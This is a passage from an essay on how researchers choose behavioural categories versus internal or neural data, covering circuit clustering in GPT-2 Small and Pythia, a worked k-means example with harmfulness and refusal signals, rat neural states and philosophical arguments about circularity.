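Two circuits with 150 signals each, 100 of them shared, contain 200 distinct signals in total. They share half of these, so the distance between them is 0.5. The researchers then repeatedly merged the closest groups of prompts. The prompts used 15 templates with different wording, and the right name came before the other name in some prompts and after it in others.

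The circuits fell into clear families, but the families differed between models. GPT-2 Small had two, one for each order of the names, and wording made little difference. Pythia-160M had more and smaller families, divided by wording. A researcher who had decided in advance to divide the task by name order would have matched the families in GPT-2 Small but not those in Pythia-160M.

Franco and colleagues also examined why the two families in GPT-2 Small differ. In both, the same attention head copies the right name to the output, but it receives different signals. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the right name, "Kelly", is the second of the pair. Four earlier heads mark it with a signal that an automatic labelling system described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the right name comes first, this signal would mark the wrong name, and the head relies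 on more general cues about repeated structure.

The labels are the least certain part of this explanation. A language model wrote them from examples that activated each signal, and they were then checked with another automated test. In GPT-2 Small, 63% of the signals had a label that fitted better than chance, compared with 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive, not conclusive.

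Different circuits don't establish different mechanisms either. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* points out that Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit from one family works on prompts from the other, so the circuits could be largely interchangeable, like those for common and rare words. The signals weaken this objection somewhat, because they identify a difference in the information that a head receives as well as in the connections. A transfer test would still be needed to show how much that difference affects the model's answer.

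### Choices within internal data

Researchers using any of these methods still have to decide what to compare, how to measure similarity and how many groups to allow. Each decision resembles one they would otherwise have made about behaviour.

A task can look like one behaviour or several, depending on what researchers compare. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared prompts that give a model examples of a task with prompts that give it instructions. On average, the two styles shared 73% of the attention heads that the researchers had linked to a task, which suggests a common mechanism. Franco and colleagues also found that a multilingual model reused the same components for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the name task, but that some of the signals passing between them were specific to a language. Researchers would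 therefore group the four languages together if they compared components, but would partly separate them if they compared signals.

The measure of similarity matters as much. Suppose researchers describe a model's activity on each of four kinds of request with two numbers, one related to harmfulness and the other to refusal (the numbers are invented).

| Request | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
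|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | 3 | 2 |
| Harmful, accepted | 3 | 0 |
| Harmless, refused | 0 | 2 |
| Harmless, accepted | 0 | 0 |

The k-means algorithm looks for the two groups with the smallest total squared distance between the examples and their group's average. Grouping the requests by harmfulness puts each one 1 unit from its group's average, for a total of 4, while grouping them by refusal puts each one 1.5 units away, for a total of 9. The algorithm therefore groups them by harmfulness. But if the researchers had measured refusal in units half as large, its values would be 4 and 0. The total for grouping by harmfulness would then be 16 and the total for refusal would still be 9, so the algorithm would group the requests by refusal. The model's activity is the same in both cases and doesn't determine which units are correct.

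The number of groups is usually uncertain too. Michaud and colleagues set theirs to 400. Franco and colleagues had to choose how dissimilar two groups could be and still be merged, and depending on that limit they could get anything from one family per prompt to a single family for all of them. For the rats, Bagi and colleagues tested models with between 5 and 45 states on trials they had not used for fitting. A ten-state model predicted the activity best in their reference session, but they chose 11 states because the extra one gave a clearer picture of two behaviours, travelling back to the start-box and interacting with the experimenter.

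So behaviour influenced categories that came from neural data. This probably did not create the main result, because models with 9 to 16 states gave similar results and the match with behaviour was far better than chance. But the correspondence with those two behaviours is weaker evidence than it would have been if Bagi and colleagues had fixed the number of states beforehand. The model also used a stickiness setting, as MoSeq does. They acknowledge that the length of their states, often many seconds, is probably due in part to their methods.

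Behaviour is also needed to work out what a group means. Two of the rats' states occurred when the animal was resting and looked the same on video. They might correspond to different mental activities, such as planning and inattention, or the model might have split one state in two. Neural data can't settle this without some difference in what the rat does, or would do if experimenters intervened. Similarly, when Rai and colleagues clustered examples before searching for circuits, they had to use the task labels afterwards to find out what each group contained.

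### What behaviour alone cannot decide

The case for studying behaviour first has a corresponding weakness. Suppose that two models, $M_1$ and $M_2$, give every observed behaviour $B$ the same probability. Bayes' theorem compares them by

$$\frac{P(M_1\mid B)}{P(M_2\mid B)}=\frac{P(B\mid M_1)}{P(B\mid M_2)}\times\frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)}.$$

The first fraction on the right is 1, so the behaviour does not change the researcher's relative confidence in the two models, however many trials there are.

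Krakauer and colleagues report that gerbils locate sounds with a different algorithm and a different circuit from barn owls. The description "locating a sound from the difference between the ears" fits both animals, so researchers needed to examine the gerbil's brain to find out that Jeffress's algorithm, which had worked well for owls, did not apply. In his interview with Rutt, Krakauer accepts that neural data can "break the tie" between algorithms in such cases.

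Niv could reply that a better behavioural experiment will often distinguish two models before neural data are needed. Models that predict the same choices may predict different response times, or different errors when the task becomes harder, and fitted models of behaviour depend on such differences. This is a good reason not to turn to neural recordings too soon. But a better experiment doesn't help when two algorithms predict the same behaviour in every condition an experimenter can create, or when nobody has thought of the second algorithm. Psychologists could have tested skill learning separately from recall at any time, but the division became hard to ignore only after H.M.'s operation.

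Language models can also behave alike for different reasons. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites Mahaut and Franzon (2025), who found that models can repeat themselves in superficially similar ways using qualitatively different internal computations. Stopping the repetition might require a different remedy for each computation, and the repeated text would not show which one was needed.

### Revising categories and mechanisms in turn

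Neither side holds the extreme version of its position. Krakauer and colleagues write that work on neurons feeds back into theories of the algorithm, and Buzsáki's laboratory relates neural sequences to what rats do. Many researchers therefore favour working in both directions. They start with a provisional behavioural category, look for its mechanism, change the category if the mechanism divides or combines the cases differently, and then look for the mechanism again.

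van Bree (2023), in *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience*, proposes a more definite division of labour. In a "premechanism" stage, researchers link the computations that make up a mental ability to activity in the brain, which narrows down where and when the mechanism operates. In the next stage, they establish how interactions between the parts carry out the computation. This is a sensible way to organise research, but it depends on having identified the right computations, and the dispute is about how to do that.

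Craver has argued that facts about mechanisms are not enough to determine which categories are correct. Researchers must first decide how different two mechanisms must be to count as different kinds, and where each mechanism ends. Those decisions depend partly on what they want to explain. Francken, Slors and Craver (2022) developed this argument into three linked problems. *Language and/or memory* summarises their argument as a warning that using neural data to revise mental categories is less straightforward than advocates of the practice suppose.

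Suppose people recall a list of words in one task and recognise photographs in another, and researchers want to know whether both tasks measure episodic memory, the memory for particular events. They can't observe episodic memory except through some task, so they might check whether the two tasks use the same neural mechanism. Brain activity will differ because one task involves words and the other pictures. The researchers have to decide which differences to ignore, and which active regions are part of the mechanism rather than only supporting it. To decide, they need to know which mental capacity the mechanism is supposed to explain, which is what they were trying to find out.

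One reply is that science often improves its measurements in this way without becoming circular. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes how people first judged thermometers by their rough agreement with sensations of hot and cold, then came to trust thermometers over those sensations. They did so because thermometers gave consistent readings and agreed with one another in ways that touch did not. The first standard only had to be good enough to help build a better one. Similarly, the broad category of memory was good enough for the discovery in H.M. that led researchers to divide it.

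However, agreement between a behavioural category and the internal data does not show that the category is the best one, because a worse category can agree with the data too. In the example with harmfulness and refusal, suppose researchers first group requests by refusal, using the original units. They compute the average activity of each group and move any request that is closer to the other group's average. Every request is 1.5 units from its own average and 2.5 from the other, so nothing moves, and the category matches the internal data. If they start with harmfulness instead, nothing moves either, but the grouping fits better, with a total squared distance of 4 instead of 9. Researchers who started with refusal would never discover this by repeating the same two steps. They would have to start again from a different category and compare the results.

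A second safeguard is to test a revised category on data that played no part in revising it. Zhao and colleagues did this after separating harmfulness from refusal in a model's activity. Their steering experiment tested the distinction on the model's answers to a question they had not used to find it. The experiment could have failed, whereas relabelling the same activity would have been circular.

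The worry about circularity is also weaker if categories and mechanisms don't have to match one to one. *Cognitive Capacities as Functional Natural Kinds* treats mental capacities as stable dispositions that scientists can study at several levels, and argues against revising them for purely philosophical reasons. On this kind of view, owls and gerbils can share the capacity to locate sounds even though their brains do it differently. Scientists have reason to explain the two animals separately, but can still call both abilities sound localisation.

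This reply works well when researchers care about what a system achieves. It is less helpful when they want to predict the effects of an intervention, because damage to delay lines would affect an owl in ways that it might not affect a gerbil. The same applies to a language model that completes sentences about Mary and John. One category is enough to measure the model's accuracy, but researchers who want to predict which sentences it will get wrong after they remove the signal for "second item in a parallel pair" have to include the order of the names in their description, at least for GPT-2 Small.
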